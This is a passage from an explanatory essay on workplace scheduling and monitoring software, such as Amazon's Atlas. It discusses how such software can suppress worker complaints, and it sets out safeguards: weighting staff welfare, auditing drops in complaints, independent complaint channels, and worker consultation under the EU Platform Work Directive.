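### Counting welfare as well as unrest

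The most direct safeguard is to have the program also account for how well staff are doing. Suppose the supermarket's staff would together value two weeks' notice at $300 a week, and separating the six people would be as bad for staff as losing $150 a week. If the program counts those amounts in full, the total cost of posting rotas early falls from $500 to $200 and the total cost of separation rises from $300 to $450, so the program now posts the rotas early.

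The result depends on the weight given to staff welfare, though: if the firm counts a dollar of it as less than about 44 cents, the program still separates the six. A stricter rule would forbid any decision that leaves staff worse off than making no change would. This would rule out separation at any weight, but it would also block a necessary cut in hours when sales fall, so the firm would need exceptions and someone to police them.

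Welfare is also hard to measure with surveys. Amazon's daily questions feed into Atlas, and a worker who knows this may prefer to say everything is fine. Some measures, such as missed breaks, injuries and notice of shifts, depend less on what workers are willing to say. CEPS proposes requiring developers and employers to test systems for their effects on autonomy, predictability and fairness. It also argues that employers' own risk assessments are not enough, because employers have so much more power than workers.

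### Checking whether complaints stopped for a good reason

An auditor can look for reactions that an employer has muted. Amazon's list of complaints would be a good place to start. If complaints about rest breaks on Staten Island stopped, the auditor could check whether people got longer breaks. If they didn't, the auditor could find out what happened to the people who had complained. They might have left or had their hours cut.

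Absences and resignations can also reveal grievances that workers don't voice. But where jobs are scarce, workers may rarely complain, miss work or quit even when they have grievances, and the auditor would have to interview them in private. Some complaints fade even though nobody has fixed the problem or pressured anyone to keep quiet, as when a worker gets used to a noisy playlist. So an unexplained drop in complaints is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove suppression.

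The bigger problem is getting access to companies' internal records. The public learned about Atlas only because a union took Amazon to a labor board. An employer that hires its own auditor can decide what the auditor sees, and few employers would volunteer a spreadsheet like Amazon's. Delivery platforms know which loopholes they closed after couriers resisted, but an outsider would struggle to find out whether the platforms also dealt with the low fees that caused the resistance.

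### Complaints that the software cannot reach

If a program can delete complaints, rank them or decide who gets to make them, it can lower their number directly. Keeping the complaint system under separate control prevents this, but it may not be enough. Amazon doesn't control Reddit, but Atlas still reads what workers post there. Workers also need a channel that the program can't read.

But a program that never sees complaints can't learn to avoid causing them. A union or an outside firm could run the complaint channel and pass on only monthly totals for each topic and site. Each total would have to cover enough people to hide who complained, since a single complaint from a night crew of four could easily be traced. The union or firm could also keep the names for an auditor, who would need them to find out what happened to people who stopped complaining.

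A private channel is of little use if nobody reads the complaints or can act on them. Martin Adam told the University of Göttingen that complaints can reveal bad rules and design flaws, and that platforms should create real opportunities for feedback and escalation. Lee and colleagues conclude that workers directed by software need to be able to inspect and contest its patterns over time.

### Consulting workers before the software arrives

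Consultation could rule out some uses of a forecast before anyone builds it. Staff could agree that the supermarket's program may use complaints to change rotas but not to decide who works with whom. Novara Media's *No, ‘Transparency’ Won’t Stop Amazon Being a Crappy Employer* (2023) reports that in 2021 the TUC, which represents British trade unions, called for a legal duty to consult unions about high-risk uses of AI at work. CEPS wants workers' representatives to help decide how to weigh workers' interests against cost and productivity, and to have technical support so that they can judge the answers they get.

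The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, forbids companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps from using personal data to predict whether people will exercise their rights to organize, bargain collectively or take collective action. The companies also may not process data from private conversations, and they must give people a way to communicate privately with each other that the platform doesn't monitor.

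Platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing these systems or changing them substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform must pay for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems' decisions at least every two years and involve the representatives in the evaluation.

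Amazon's warehouses fall outside the directive because they are not digital labor platforms. Even if the directive covered them, Amazon could argue that a score for a whole building is not personal data. A court might then have to decide whether collecting individual workers' comments to calculate the score breaks the ban. The duty to consult covers employees' representatives, but many couriers are officially self-employed, and consultation does not give workers a veto.

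EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law, so there has been almost no time to see how well its duties work in practice. If a country misses the deadline, workers such as couriers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until national law includes it.

Critics of consultation argue that it is slow, and *WeBuildAI* took a year to design a program with 23 people. For the firm with ten slack hours per worker, the best cut would save $4,000 a week. If the firm would have chosen that cut anyway, six months of talks would cost it $104,000. But if it was about to cut all ten hours, it would have lost $5,000 a week once people reacted, so the delay would save it money. Staff can also agree on the objective and its limits once, instead of discussing every rota, and reopen the discussion when the software changes substantially.

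Another criticism is that consultation favors organized groups. A union may speak mainly for long-serving day staff, while new hires and agency workers get the worst shifts. In Boston, the families who stood to gain from the new school hours had probably followed the plan less closely than those who protested. To also hear from people who rarely volunteer, an employer could add a random sample of staff to the discussions and pay them for their time.

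If the employer alone runs a staff panel, it could use the panel as evidence that workers already have a voice and don't need a union. Fong reports that Amazon's training material similarly emphasizes a direct relationship between managers and workers, rather than one in which a union speaks for workers. It teaches managers to listen with "care and empathy," partly to reduce an emotional person's "resistance to logic." A staff panel would be more credible if workers chose its members and it could publish its objections without the company's permission.
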